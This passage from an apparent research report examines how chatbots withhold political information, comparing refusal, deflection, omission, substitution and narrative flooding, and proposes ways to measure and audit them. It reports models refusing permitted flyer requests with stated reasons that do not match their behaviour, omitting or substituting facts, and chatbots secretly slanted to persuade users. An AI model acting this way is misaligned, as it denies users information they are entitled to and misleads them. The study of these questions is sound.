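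The models often gave reasons for refusing, but the reasons didn't match which requests they refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four out of five requests for a flyer about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and wrote in one reply that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". Yet it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, while refusing every request about Xi Jinping, the King of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince.

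Gemini 3 Pro refused to write three of five flyers about Xi on the grounds that it didn't produce material attacking world leaders, but it wrote all the flyers about Trump, Charles and Erdoğan. When it refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, it nearly always mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch.

As far as the Oversight Board could tell, the general rules about world leaders didn't exist. It warns that a model's explanation isn't a reliable account of why it refused. A model can learn from news stories that insulting the Thai king is illegal and then cite that law in a refusal, even if the company never trained it to follow Thai law. For the same reason, a refusal that doesn't mention a law might still be the result of one.

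The Board doesn't claim to know what caused the differences it found, but says that biases in the training data, side effects of later training and deliberate company policies may all contribute. In their published policies, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local laws, but this doesn't explain why a model would apply Thai law to someone in Australia.

### Whether to call it censorship

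Calvert describes what the Board found as censorship, even though the cause is unknown. The Board writes only that the pattern "could constitute censorship-by-proxy". Pan and Xu use "censorship" only for restrictions that a government mandates.

There is a good case for not calling private safety policies censorship. A company that declines to write a flyer doesn't stop anyone from writing, printing or distributing it. The user can write it without help or ask Grok 4 Fast, which never refused. We don't normally call newspapers censors for rejecting articles, or ghostwriters for turning down clients. Forcing companies to produce every kind of political material would restrict their freedom. "Censorship" also suggests an intent to suppress information, which none of these studies can show for the American models. Applying the word to every refusal that involves politics would also include refusals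 to help rig an election.

However, private companies do much of China's censoring, so a restriction can still be censorship when a company imposes it. Switching apps may not help the user, because many products run on a few companies' models. The Oversight Board points out that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under United Nations principles, and that international law gives political criticism especially strong protection. If someone in Brisbane can't get a flyer because of a Thai law, that law has restricted speech in Australia, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

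The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about who is responsible and the other about what happens to users. In a 2025 chapter for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, Greene and Shapiro use the more neutral terms "hard moderation" for refusals and "soft moderation" for steering an answer away from what the user requested. They found no refusals in their own test. But when they asked GPT and DeepSeek for social media posts that took the negative side on 19 issues, both models argued the opposite side 22% of the time. GPT resisted arguing against free speech, and DeepSeek resisted claiming that China was destabilising the Middle East.

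Greene and Shapiro attribute these differences to the companies' design choices, because they think large commercial models learn from similar data. This explanation is doubtful for a comparison between an American and a Chinese model, since Waight and colleagues showed that adding state media to a model's training text can change its answers about China.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* tries to separate censorship from safety by measurement. The researchers first gave seven models politically sensitive requests, then removed everything except the topic and asked whether the model could answer questions about it. If a model still refuses, the danger of the original request can't be the reason, so they count the refusal as censorship. They also calculate the share of refusals that disappears:

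S = 1 − (refusal rate for topics alone ÷ refusal rate for the original requests)

If a model refused 40% of the original requests and 10% of the bare topics, S would be 0.75, because three-quarters of its refusals would have disappeared, and its censorship rate would be 10%. By this measure, most of the models censored something. But a model can agree to discuss Tibet and then refuse the first real question, so the method can miss political refusals. It can also overcount them, because a cautious model may refuse even a bare topic such as "ethnic cleansing" for safety reasons. Even a clear refusal to discuss a political topic doesn't show that a government required it.

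"Censorship" fits best where we can identify the authority behind a restriction, so it is a reasonable word for refusals that China's Interim Measures require. It's harder to say whether it applies to each extra refusal that a company adds out of caution. There is no evidence that a government ordered Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about the King of Cambodia, and "refusal" describes what happened without implying a cause.

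The companies could provide some of the missing evidence. The Oversight Board wants them to publish government requests that affect what their models produce, and to tell users when a law or company policy has changed an answer. At present, someone who asks Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer about the Thai king may learn that Thailand has a lèse-majesté law, but not whether Google wanted the model to follow it.

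## Which forms users notice

A user can tell when a chatbot refuses to write a flyer and can ask another one, but may not notice when an answer about Tiananmen Square leaves out the killings. Margaret Roberts argues that resistance to online censorship depends on whether people know about it, want the missing information and have the means to get it. Wanting the information and being able to get it don't help much if people don't know about the censorship.

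Noticing censorship can also make people more interested in the censored information. This is called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, who drew attention to pictures of her Malibu home by trying to get them taken off the internet. Roberts said in an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that visible censorship signals that the government is trying to hide something.

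There is little research on what chatbot users notice, so most of the evidence comes from older media.

### When Instagram stopped working

Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied the Chinese government's block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. They collected 419,279 posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who posted from the mainland after the block must have used a VPN. The sample averaged 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 after it, so about 53% kept posting.

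Many of them had probably just installed their first VPN. In one day, VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. New Twitter accounts on the mainland rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Twitter use in Hong Kong didn't jump, and the mainland increase came with the block rather than with the start of the protests, so the block is a more likely cause than the protests.

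The new Twitter users weren't especially political. Almost 80% of the accounts they first followed were about arts, entertainment or sport, and only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned politics in Hong Kong, compared with 3% for existing users. By their second day, they were beginning to resemble existing users. Views of Wikipedia pages that China blocked, including pages about the 1989 crackdown, also rose, although the researchers couldn't distinguish mainland readers from others.

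Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". It differs from the Streisand effect because the block didn't make Instagram more popular. People wanted their old habit back, and the tool that restored it also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. Hobbs and Roberts expect this mainly when a block is sudden, when what people lose is hard to replace, and when they are unlikely to be punished for getting around it.

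Chatbots rarely interrupt users' habits as the Instagram block did. If a model has never described the killings around Tiananmen Square, its users haven't lost anything they were used to. A chatbot that suddenly stopped answering medical questions would be a closer parallel. The block is therefore useful evidence about conspicuous refusals but provides very little evidence about omissions.

### East German viewers with a second source

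False or incomplete news is harder to notice than a blocked app, but many East Germans could spot it in 1989 because they also watched West German television.

*Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2019) combined 17,551 approval ratings from weekly surveys about East German state media with daily records of West German news reports. The data came from a period when the East German government was trying to play down a wave of emigration. The researchers could compare times when Western news was reporting different things, and places that could and couldn't receive it. People with access to Western television strongly disapproved of the blatant censorship on the state news.

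This is a strong design because people around Dresden, where Western signals were poor, saw the same state broadcasts as viewers elsewhere in East Germany but had less to check them against. Still, the surveys measured approval, not whether viewers had spotted a particular falsehood. Western news also criticized the East German government, and that alone could have turned some viewers against state media.

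Gläßel and Paula add that accusations of censorship can damage honest news organisations, which sometimes have to hold back a story because they can't confirm it. So a good test of whether people notice control also has to count how often they suspect it when there isn't any.

### Noticing without objecting

People who find out about censorship don't always mind it much. *Knowing Is Disturbing* (Guo and Kostka, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 4,507 people in China, along with 50 interviews. Telling participants about the repressive side of eight kinds of digital surveillance and censorship slightly increased their negative emotions, reduced their positive ones much more, and lowered their support for the practices. The effects were weaker for censorship than for surveillance, and strongest when people felt that a measure targeted them personally.

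Attitudes also worsened much less when the questions were about real situations instead of hypothetical ones. Guo and Kostka suggest that participants may have been hiding their real opinions or rationalising something they have to live with.

The political scientist Zirui Yang (2024), in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes*, argues that many people in China see censorship as a normal part of running the internet. One reason is that censors also remove so much material that isn't politically threatening. *Censoring the Small Stuff*, a summary of Yang's 2025 article, reports that most of 28 million censored articles had nothing to do with politically threatening topics. Yang then showed some survey participants examples of censored political material and others a mixture of political and non-political examples. The second group expressed more support for censorship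 and for the regime.

Taking part in censorship seems to have a similar effect. According to *Participatory Censorship in Authoritarian Regimes*, a summary of another of Yang's articles, more than half of respondents had reported content for removal. When Yang encouraged people to report simulated posts, their support for the censorship system rose.

Chatbots refuse many kinds of requests, so someone who has seen a model decline to write malware or give out a home address might assume that a refusal to discuss Xi Jinping is another safety rule. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it's right, users could notice every refusal and still not suspect political control. A survey should therefore ask separately whether people noticed that something was missing, why they thought it was missing, and whether they objected.

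### What gives each form away

The five forms demand different things of a user who has only the response to go on.

| Form | What could give it away | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The response says or shows that no answer is coming | Nothing |
| Deflection | The response doesn't address the question | Only what they asked |
| Omission | Usually nothing in the response | At least one of the missing facts |
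| Substitution | A claim that seems wrong, or wording that sounds official | The correct answer, or what official language sounds like |
| Narrative flooding | A lot of material that the user didn't ask for | What they asked; for flooding across many answers, what other conversations look like |

This suggests that refusal is the easiest form to notice, followed by deflection, and that omission and plausible substitutions are the hardest. Some answers won't fit this prediction. A good deflection can feel like an introduction to the subject, and a clumsy substitution is obvious.

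Two of the answers that Pan and Xu collected show how much a reader might have to know to notice a problem. The answer about internet censorship that left out the Great Firewall described the government's measures as creating a "clean space" and protecting people's cultural rights. A reader who had never heard of the firewall would have only the tone as a reason for suspicion. The reply that cast doubt on whether Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist ended with a request for more context and a promise to try to provide accurate information. A reader who wasn't sure of the name might well conclude that they had got it wrong.

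### What chatbot users have noticed so far

No published experiment appears to test whether users notice all five forms. The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot responses each.

Participants chose a topic from a list and received a question and a motive to imagine. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches might imagine being a camper learning survival skills or a criminal who wants to burn evidence. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance. Half answered the question fully, and the rest were either refusals of three kinds or deliberately vague answers, which the study calls "partial compliance".

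The table shows how the average ratings differed from those for full answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Response | How far the chatbot complied | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −4.18 | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with explanation | −3.39 | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Redirection | −3.13 | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
| Partial compliance | −1.34 | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 |

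Participants reacted less than half as negatively to vague answers as to direct refusals. The first column is the study's closest measure of what people noticed. Participants thought vague answers were less compliant than full ones, so at least some could tell that something was lacking. But the drop in perceived compliance was only about a third as large as for direct refusals.

An average like this can't show how many people noticed. Every participant might have found the answer slightly vague and taken off about a point, or a third might have seen through it and taken off four points while the rest saw nothing wrong.

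When participants rated how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose, they rated the vague answers about as transparent as the refusals with explanations, although only the refusals told them that the chatbot was withholding something. A company that used such ratings to improve its chatbot could end up making its withholding harder to see.

The study was about safety topics and satisfaction, and it didn't test whether people can detect political control. It probably made vagueness easier to spot than in ordinary use, because many of the questions were about familiar subjects, such as how vaccines work, and participants saw full answers alongside the vague ones. None of the responses was an example of substitution or flooding. The participants were all in the United States, and people used to heavier censorship might react differently.

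In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed US political topics with a model that was biased towards liberals, biased towards conservatives or neutral, without being told which. The biased models influenced people's opinions and decisions even when the bias went against their own politics. This shows that a slanted model can persuade people who haven't been warned, but not whether they noticed the slant, because people can notice a slant and still find the arguments convincing.

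A small 2025 study, *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, checked 368 replies from a chatbot that explains privacy policies. Twelve replies ignored or left out relevant information unless the user explicitly asked for it, which frustrated some participants, especially those looking for specific details. Another 12 repeated the policies' reassuring, marketing-like language, which also irritated some participants.

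These people knew what they wanted to find out, which probably helped them notice. Someone who asks whether a company sells their location data will see that the reply never mentions location, but someone who asks whether the policy is "okay" probably won't. The researchers found the omissions by checking the replies themselves, so the count of 12 doesn't show what share users would have caught.

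### How to measure detection

A proper test would show people both controlled and uncontrolled answers and ask them to identify the controlled ones. For each question, the researchers would prepare a complete answer and a version that differs only in using one of the five forms. The versions should match in tone and, except for refusals, in length, or participants may learn to suspect short answers. Each participant should see only one version of each answer.

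The test produces two numbers for each form. The hit rate is the share of controlled answers that people correctly call controlled. The false-alarm rate is the share of uncontrolled answers that they wrongly call controlled. Psychologists combine the two into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. If people can't tell the two kinds of answer apart, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are equal and d′ is zero.

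Suppose people correctly flag 90% of refusals and wrongly flag 5% of the uncontrolled answers shown with them. Then d′ = 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. If the rates for omissions are 20% and 10%, d′ = −0.84 − (−1.28), or about 0.4. The last column of the table converts these invented results into how often the same people would pick out the controlled answer if they saw both versions side by side, under the usual assumptions behind d′.

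| Invented case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Correct choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 98% |
| Omission | 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 62% |
| Omission, very suspicious users | 60% | 50% | 0.3 | 57% |

The suspicious users catch three times as many omissions as the others, but only because they distrust half of everything they read. They are worse at telling answers with omissions from complete ones (their d′ is lower), so a study that reported only hit rates would wrongly conclude that they are better at it.

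If the uncontrolled answers are all fluent and complete, refusals will be easy to spot. To test refusals, the researchers should therefore include some uncontrolled answers in which the model honestly admits it doesn't know something, and others that begin with a caveat and then answer fully. To test omissions, they should include short answers that contain everything important. To test flooding, they should include long answers with useful background.

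Small values of d′ also take a lot of data to measure. With 100 omissions and 100 uncontrolled answers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.44 would run from roughly 0 to 0.9, so researchers could barely tell whether people noticed anything. With 400 of each, it would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. These figures assume independent judgements, but judgements by the same person usually aren't independent, so a real study would need more. If people flag all or none of the answers, d′ becomes infinite. To prevent this, researchers normally add half a response to each count and one to each total.

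A bigger difficulty is that the test tells people to look for control. Hardly anyone reads a chatbot's answer looking for it, so the results would be closer to an upper limit on how often users notice. The researchers could ask a separate group whether the answer covered everything they wanted to know, without mentioning control, and count how many people mention the missing information unprompted.

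However well the researchers design this test, it will miss flooding that is spread across many answers. Participants would need to see a whole set of answers to notice it, which ordinary users never do.

### Prior knowledge, second sources and labels

Prior knowledge is likely to matter most for noticing omission. Suppose one in eight participants already knows about the Tiananmen killings and flags the incomplete answer 90% of the time. Everyone else flags it 10% of the time, the same rate at which they flag an uncontrolled answer. The overall hit rate is then 20%, as in the table, but d′ is zero for the seven in eight participants who didn't already know about the killings.

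The researchers should therefore ask participants what they know about each subject before the test and report the results separately. They should mix these questions with others on unrelated subjects, because asking "Did the army kill anyone?" would give away the missing fact.

A second source can replace some of this knowledge, as Western television did for East Germans. A chatbot user could ask another model the same question and compare the answers. This works only if the second model doesn't have the same gap, and it may well have it if the models learned from similar text or one imitates the other. A news archive or an encyclopedia may be a better check. To measure how much a second answer helps, researchers could show it alongside the first to half the participants in an experiment and compare d′ between the two groups.

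Even with a second source, people have to compare the two carefully, which is difficult even for software. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did poorly at detecting what someone had removed from a text, and did worse when less was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, got better results by listing the facts in the original consultation and checking the notes for each one. A list might also help people, although neither study tested them.

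The most direct way to help users would be to label responses in which a chatbot is withholding something. *AbsenceBench* found that models did much better when placeholders marked the gaps, which hints that labels could work, but it is unknown whether people would benefit as much. The wording of the label probably also matters a lot.

Suppose every answer carried the warning "This response may be incomplete." People might flag 50% of omissions instead of 20%, but also 35% of uncontrolled answers instead of 10%. d′ would then be about 0.4, no better than without the warning. Suppose instead that only the affected answers carried a specific label, such as "This service does not provide information about deaths in the 1989 crackdown." If people flagged 85% of those answers and still only 10% of the others, d′ would rise to about 2.3.

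A specific label turns an omission into announced control, which has the drawbacks of other refusals. Users may like the service less, and may get used to the label and stop thinking about it. If a company labels only some omissions, people may assume that unlabelled answers are complete. Labels also can't cover withholding that the company doesn't know about or won't admit, such as gaps that come from the training text and omissions that a government wants kept secret.

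## Which forms cost users the most information

A user who notices that a chatbot has withheld information still has to find it elsewhere. The loss therefore depends on how much the answer leaves out, whether the user notices, and whether they then search further. A refusal leaves out everything but is hard to miss, while an omission may leave out less and go unnoticed, so it isn't obvious which loses the user more information.

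### What students did with free access to blocked news

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) found that free access to blocked information didn't by itself lead university students in China to seek out politically sensitive news. This suggests that government blocking isn't the only reason people there lack information.

Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing in late 2015. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to get around the Great Firewall and randomly divided the rest into four groups. For 18 months, 313 students had free access to such a tool, and 650 had the same access plus four months of encouragement to read foreign news. Another 328 got only the encouragement, and 185 got neither. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. It recorded which foreign websites the students visited.

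Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it. The rest probably hadn't overlooked the message, because 86% of students who won a free video-streaming subscription in the same way activated it within a week. Even among active users of the tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. Active users spent about half their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

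Chen and Yang think an important reason for this was that students underestimated how much foreign news would add to what they could already read. Ignorance of censorship doesn't explain it, since less than 1% of the students said they were unaware of it. Fear doesn't explain it well either, because the students knew that the tool logged their browsing, and most of its users still visited pornographic sites at least once.

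The encouragement began with newsletters about foreign news sites, but these had little effect. Students could then earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding the answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They began to read the site and kept reading after the payments stopped. The lasting increase in reading time averaged 3.4 minutes a week across all the encouraged students with access. For comparison, the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States spent about 13 minutes a week on its site. When the free access ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep it.

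They also knew more about recent events that Chinese media hadn't covered, answering about 0.9 more of seven quiz questions correctly than students without access. They were 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China, such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong. Almost nobody in the study claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had invented, so the students weren't pretending to be well informed.

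"We need to tell people where to look," David Yang told the American Economic Association. Chatbot users who notice a gap may need the same help, but someone who has just been refused an answer has a specific question in mind and is probably more willing to search than the students, who had a new tool and no particular question. Most of the students also attended one of China's top universities, and other people might search more or less than they did.

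### Small costs and lost chance encounters

Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* that there is far more information online than anyone can read, so people readily give up on anything that takes extra effort. She reports that fewer moderators work at weekends, so sensitive posts stay up longer, and discussion of events that happen at weekends also lasts longer. She also reports that on a typical day in 2014, roughly 1.7% of Hong Kong's internet users posted on Twitter, compared with 0.2% in mainland China, where people needed a VPN to use it. Some of that gap must come from the popularity of Weibo, a similar Chinese service that needed no VPN.

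Some people lose more information than others. Roberts testified to Congress's China commission that the people who got around the firewall tended to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics. She compares the firewall to a regressive tax, which takes a larger share from people with less. A gap in a chatbot's answer could have a similar effect, since someone who reads several languages and pays for a second chatbot loses little from it.

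People do make the effort when they want something badly enough. After the sudden Instagram block in 2014, about half as many people posted from mainland China as before. The share of people who search seems to range from almost none to about half, depending on what they have lost.

People also learn many things without searching for them. On 19 May 2015, the Chinese government blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia. For several years before that, the censors had blocked only sensitive pages, so readers in mainland China could reach most of the site, at least in an unencrypted version. After Wikipedia made encryption mandatory, the censors could no longer see which page someone was reading. Page views fell from about 665,000 in the hour before the block to 422,000 in the hour after it.

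Many of the lost readers had been following links from the homepage. That day, the homepage featured an article about the US one-dollar coin, which had been getting about 10 views an hour the day before. The article got 150 views in the hour before the block and about 25 in the hour after. By one estimate based on comparisons like this, about 42% of the page views lost in mainland China had come from readers who found the page by chance through the homepage. These readers disproportionately viewed pages about politics and history, whereas people who went looking for a page more often wanted entertainment or science. The estimate is rough because it assumes each page's ordinary popularity didn't change from one day to the next.

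A reader who wanted a particular fact could still look it up in Baidu's online encyclopedia, but nobody can search for an article they would only have found by chance. Omissions in a chatbot's answers may do similar harm. If someone asks which books Liu Xiaobo wrote, a good answer might also mention that he died in detention, which they might not have thought to ask about.

### A simple model of the loss

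A small formula can show how these factors combine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the values that go into it.

Loss = w[1 − d·r − (1 − d)·r0]

Here w is the share of the facts that the answer withholds, or 1 minus the fact coverage. d is the chance that the user notices, r is the chance that a user who notices then finds the facts, and r0 is the chance of coming across them anyway, perhaps in the news or from a friend. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the user never gets the withheld facts.

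Suppose half of the people who notice a gap find the missing facts (r = 0.5) and 5% of the others come across them anyway (r0 = 0.05). A refusal withholds everything (w = 1), and 95% of people notice it (d = 0.95). The chance of recovering the facts is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.48, so the loss is about 0.52. An omission withholds 60% of the facts, and 10% of people notice it. The chance of recovering the facts is then 0.095, so the loss is 0.6 × 0.905, or about 0.54. The omission loses slightly more information than the refusal, even though the answer contains 40% of the facts.

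If only 10% of the people who notice a gap find the facts (r = 0.1), the loss from the refusal rises to about 0.90, but the loss from the omission rises only to 0.57. Most people who are refused give up and learn nothing, while everyone who reads the incomplete answer learns something.

The table adds the other forms, again with invented values and with r0 at 0.05.

| Form | Facts withheld (w) | Chance of noticing (d) | Loss if r = 0.5 | Loss if r = 0.1 |
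|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Deflection | 1 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Omission | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Substitution | 1 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Narrative flooding | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

Users lose the most information to substitution in both columns because the answer contains none of the facts and few people notice. Whether they lose more to refusal or omission depends on how readily people search. With these values, they lose more to omission only if at least 48% of the people who notice a gap find the facts. That threshold rises to 77% if the omission withholds only 30% of the facts and falls to 16% if it withholds 90%.

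How often each form occurs also matters. In Pan and Xu's tests in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers were evasive or ordinary mistakes, but suppose that they were all substitutions and that none overlapped with the refusals. With r = 0.5, users would lose about 19% of all the facts they asked for to refusals and about 19% to inaccurate answers. With r = 0.1, they would lose 32% to refusals and 21% to inaccurate answers.

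The value of r probably also differs between forms. A user may get past a refusal without going to another source by rewording the request, as Liu and colleagues' software often did. As for r0, facts do spread between people who live together, but not very far. Chen and Yang found that when a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too.

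More seriously, the people who notice an omission often already know one of the missing facts, so they lose the least information. For readers who know nothing about the subject, d is close to 0 and the loss is about 0.57, however willing they are to search. The average for all users therefore understates the loss for the people who most need the answer.

The formula also leaves out the time that people spend searching and, like a simple fact-coverage score, treats every fact as equally important.

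### False beliefs and lost attention

Someone who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist is worse off than someone who reads nothing about him, but the formula gives the same result for both if neither ever finds the facts. Substitution therefore needs a second measure, the false belief gained. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive either the false answer or a refusal, and later ask everyone who Liu was. If 40% of the first group and 1% of the second say he was a Japanese scientist, the false belief gained is 39 percentage points.

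Confidence also matters, because someone who is confident in a false answer has little reason to check it. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of how people in the United States and India learn about political issues from a chatbot, measured both knowledge and confidence before and after each conversation. The same design could show whether a substitution makes people more confident while making them less accurate.

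The test has to concern a specific false claim, since more information doesn't improve every belief. In Chen and Yang's experiment, students who had read foreign news predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046 points. Students without access predicted about 3,364, and the index closed at 3,307. The students who had read foreign news knew more about censored events, but their stock market forecast was less accurate. If a substitution gives an official opinion instead of a false fact, there may be no false belief to count, so researchers have to measure how far people's opinions move.

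Narrative flooding has a loss of zero in the table because the answer contains every fact. Any harm would come from readers overlooking the facts or giving them too little weight. To measure how much readers overlook, researchers could give one group four reasons for the 2019 protests in Hong Kong and another group the same four reasons followed by seven sentences of praise for the authorities. If the first group later remembers three reasons on average and the second remembers two, the flooding has reduced recall by a third. To measure how much weight readers give the facts, researchers could ask both groups to divide 100 points among the causes of the protests according to their importance.

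### Experiments with slanted chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring weight in this way. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans divide a city's remaining budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, discuss the split with a chatbot, and then revise it. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to lean liberal or conservative. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

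The slanted and neutral chatbots used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority. They differed mainly in what they stressed, with the conservative version returning to safety and veterans' sacrifices. This resembles flooding more than lying, because a chatbot can change how people weigh a decision by stressing some true things more than others.

In another task, participants asked the chatbots about obscure topics such as the Lacey Act of 1900, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was. Their opinions again tended to move in the direction of the chatbot's slant. But on topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral chatbot made people more favourable, and the liberal version had no additional effect. Researchers therefore need to know how far a supposedly neutral answer shifts opinions before they measure the effect of a slanted one.

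About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised its bias, and the slant influenced them about as much as it influenced the rest. This is only weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't help, because the sample was small and the people who noticed may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Experiments that randomly warn people give better evidence of what warnings do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation offered some protection. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot became less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. But that chatbot was trying to correct mistaken beliefs about economics, so a warning can also protect a false belief. People who distrust every answer may lose more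 information than they save.

A chatbot can influence people without secret instructions. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that three models leaned towards Joe Biden in conversations about that year's US election, and that five exchanges shifted participants' voting preferences towards him. In the large experiments behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message it had written.

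In all of these studies, the researchers chose the topics of conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead let people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a full-featured assistant and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

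The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. When it did come up, the passages were short. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, since people who had more of these conversations weren't measurably more persuaded.

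The hidden persuasion also hurt the chatbot's provider, because people in that group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. They knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

This is reassuring about flooding across answers, where a chatbot raises a subject nobody asked about. It is less informative about the other forms, because someone who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square has already chosen the subject. A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to that case. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a positive view and others a balanced one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

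These experiments show that slanted answers can change opinions. None of them measured how many facts people missed, so they don't show whether a refusal or an omission leaves people knowing less.

### When a chatbot is only one source

One objection is that people have many other sources of information. A chatbot that says nothing about Liu Xiaobo doesn't remove him from encyclopedias or newspapers. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people across the countries surveyed use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call them their main source. Use is highest among people who already follow the news closely.

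Other sources help most with the forms that people don't notice, because people who notice a gap can already go and look. If half of the people who don't notice a gap come across the facts anyway, r0 in the formula rises from 0.05 to 0.5. With r still at 0.5, the loss from the refusal falls only from 0.52 to 0.50, while the loss from the omission falls from 0.54 to 0.30.

But the survey covers only news. Someone who asks about a historical event or a dead writer may not think of it as news, and is unlikely to come across the answer in the news later. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics made up 3% to 4% of the conversations in two large collections. People have so many conversations with chatbots that even this small share amounts to a lot of political questions.

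It's less clear how often people check what a chatbot tells them. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, but only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Among those users, the share is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. People may overstate how often they check.

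Records of people's browsing suggest much less checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above the results, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits with a summary, compared with 16% of visits without one.

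The differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and type of each search, but the study was observational. People may stop because the summary has answered their question, but if it leaves out something important, they have stopped too early.

An AI answer can also lead people to more sources. In late 2024, *The Washington Post* randomly showed some readers an AI answer above its search results, with links to up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), which analysed 37,561 of these readers, found that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. This suggests that how much information users lose depends partly on how a product presents its sources. But the answers drew only on the newspaper's own articles, so the experiment can't show what happens when an answer withholds something.

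People with the fewest alternatives may also depend on chatbots the most. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that political questions made up a larger share of chatbot use in countries with more restricted media and internet access, and that people there more often used political conversations to get information. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people turn to chatbots when other sources are hard to reach. In the Reuters Institute's survey, asking a chatbot to judge a news source's reliability was especially common in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low. A slanted chatbot could steer people away from the sources that would correct it.

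In mainland China, someone who doubts one chatbot's answer will usually have to ask another Chinese chatbot, because the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Asking a second one can still help, since the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study differed greatly in how often they refused.

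## Designing an audit that covers every form

Suppose an auditor wants to find out what two chatbots withhold about Chinese politics. Counting only refusals would miss the other four forms, so the auditor has to collect answers that could contain any of the five and check each answer for all of them. The auditor's choice of questions, languages or software can also cause the audit to miss part of what the chatbots withhold.

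### Choosing the questions

Records of real censorship are a good source of questions because they show what a government has tried to suppress. Pan and Xu, for example, used events that censors had removed from social media. But these records leave out subjects that people were too frightened to write about, and they go out of date unless someone keeps updating them. Questions drawn from them also make a chatbot look much more restrictive than it is in everyday use.

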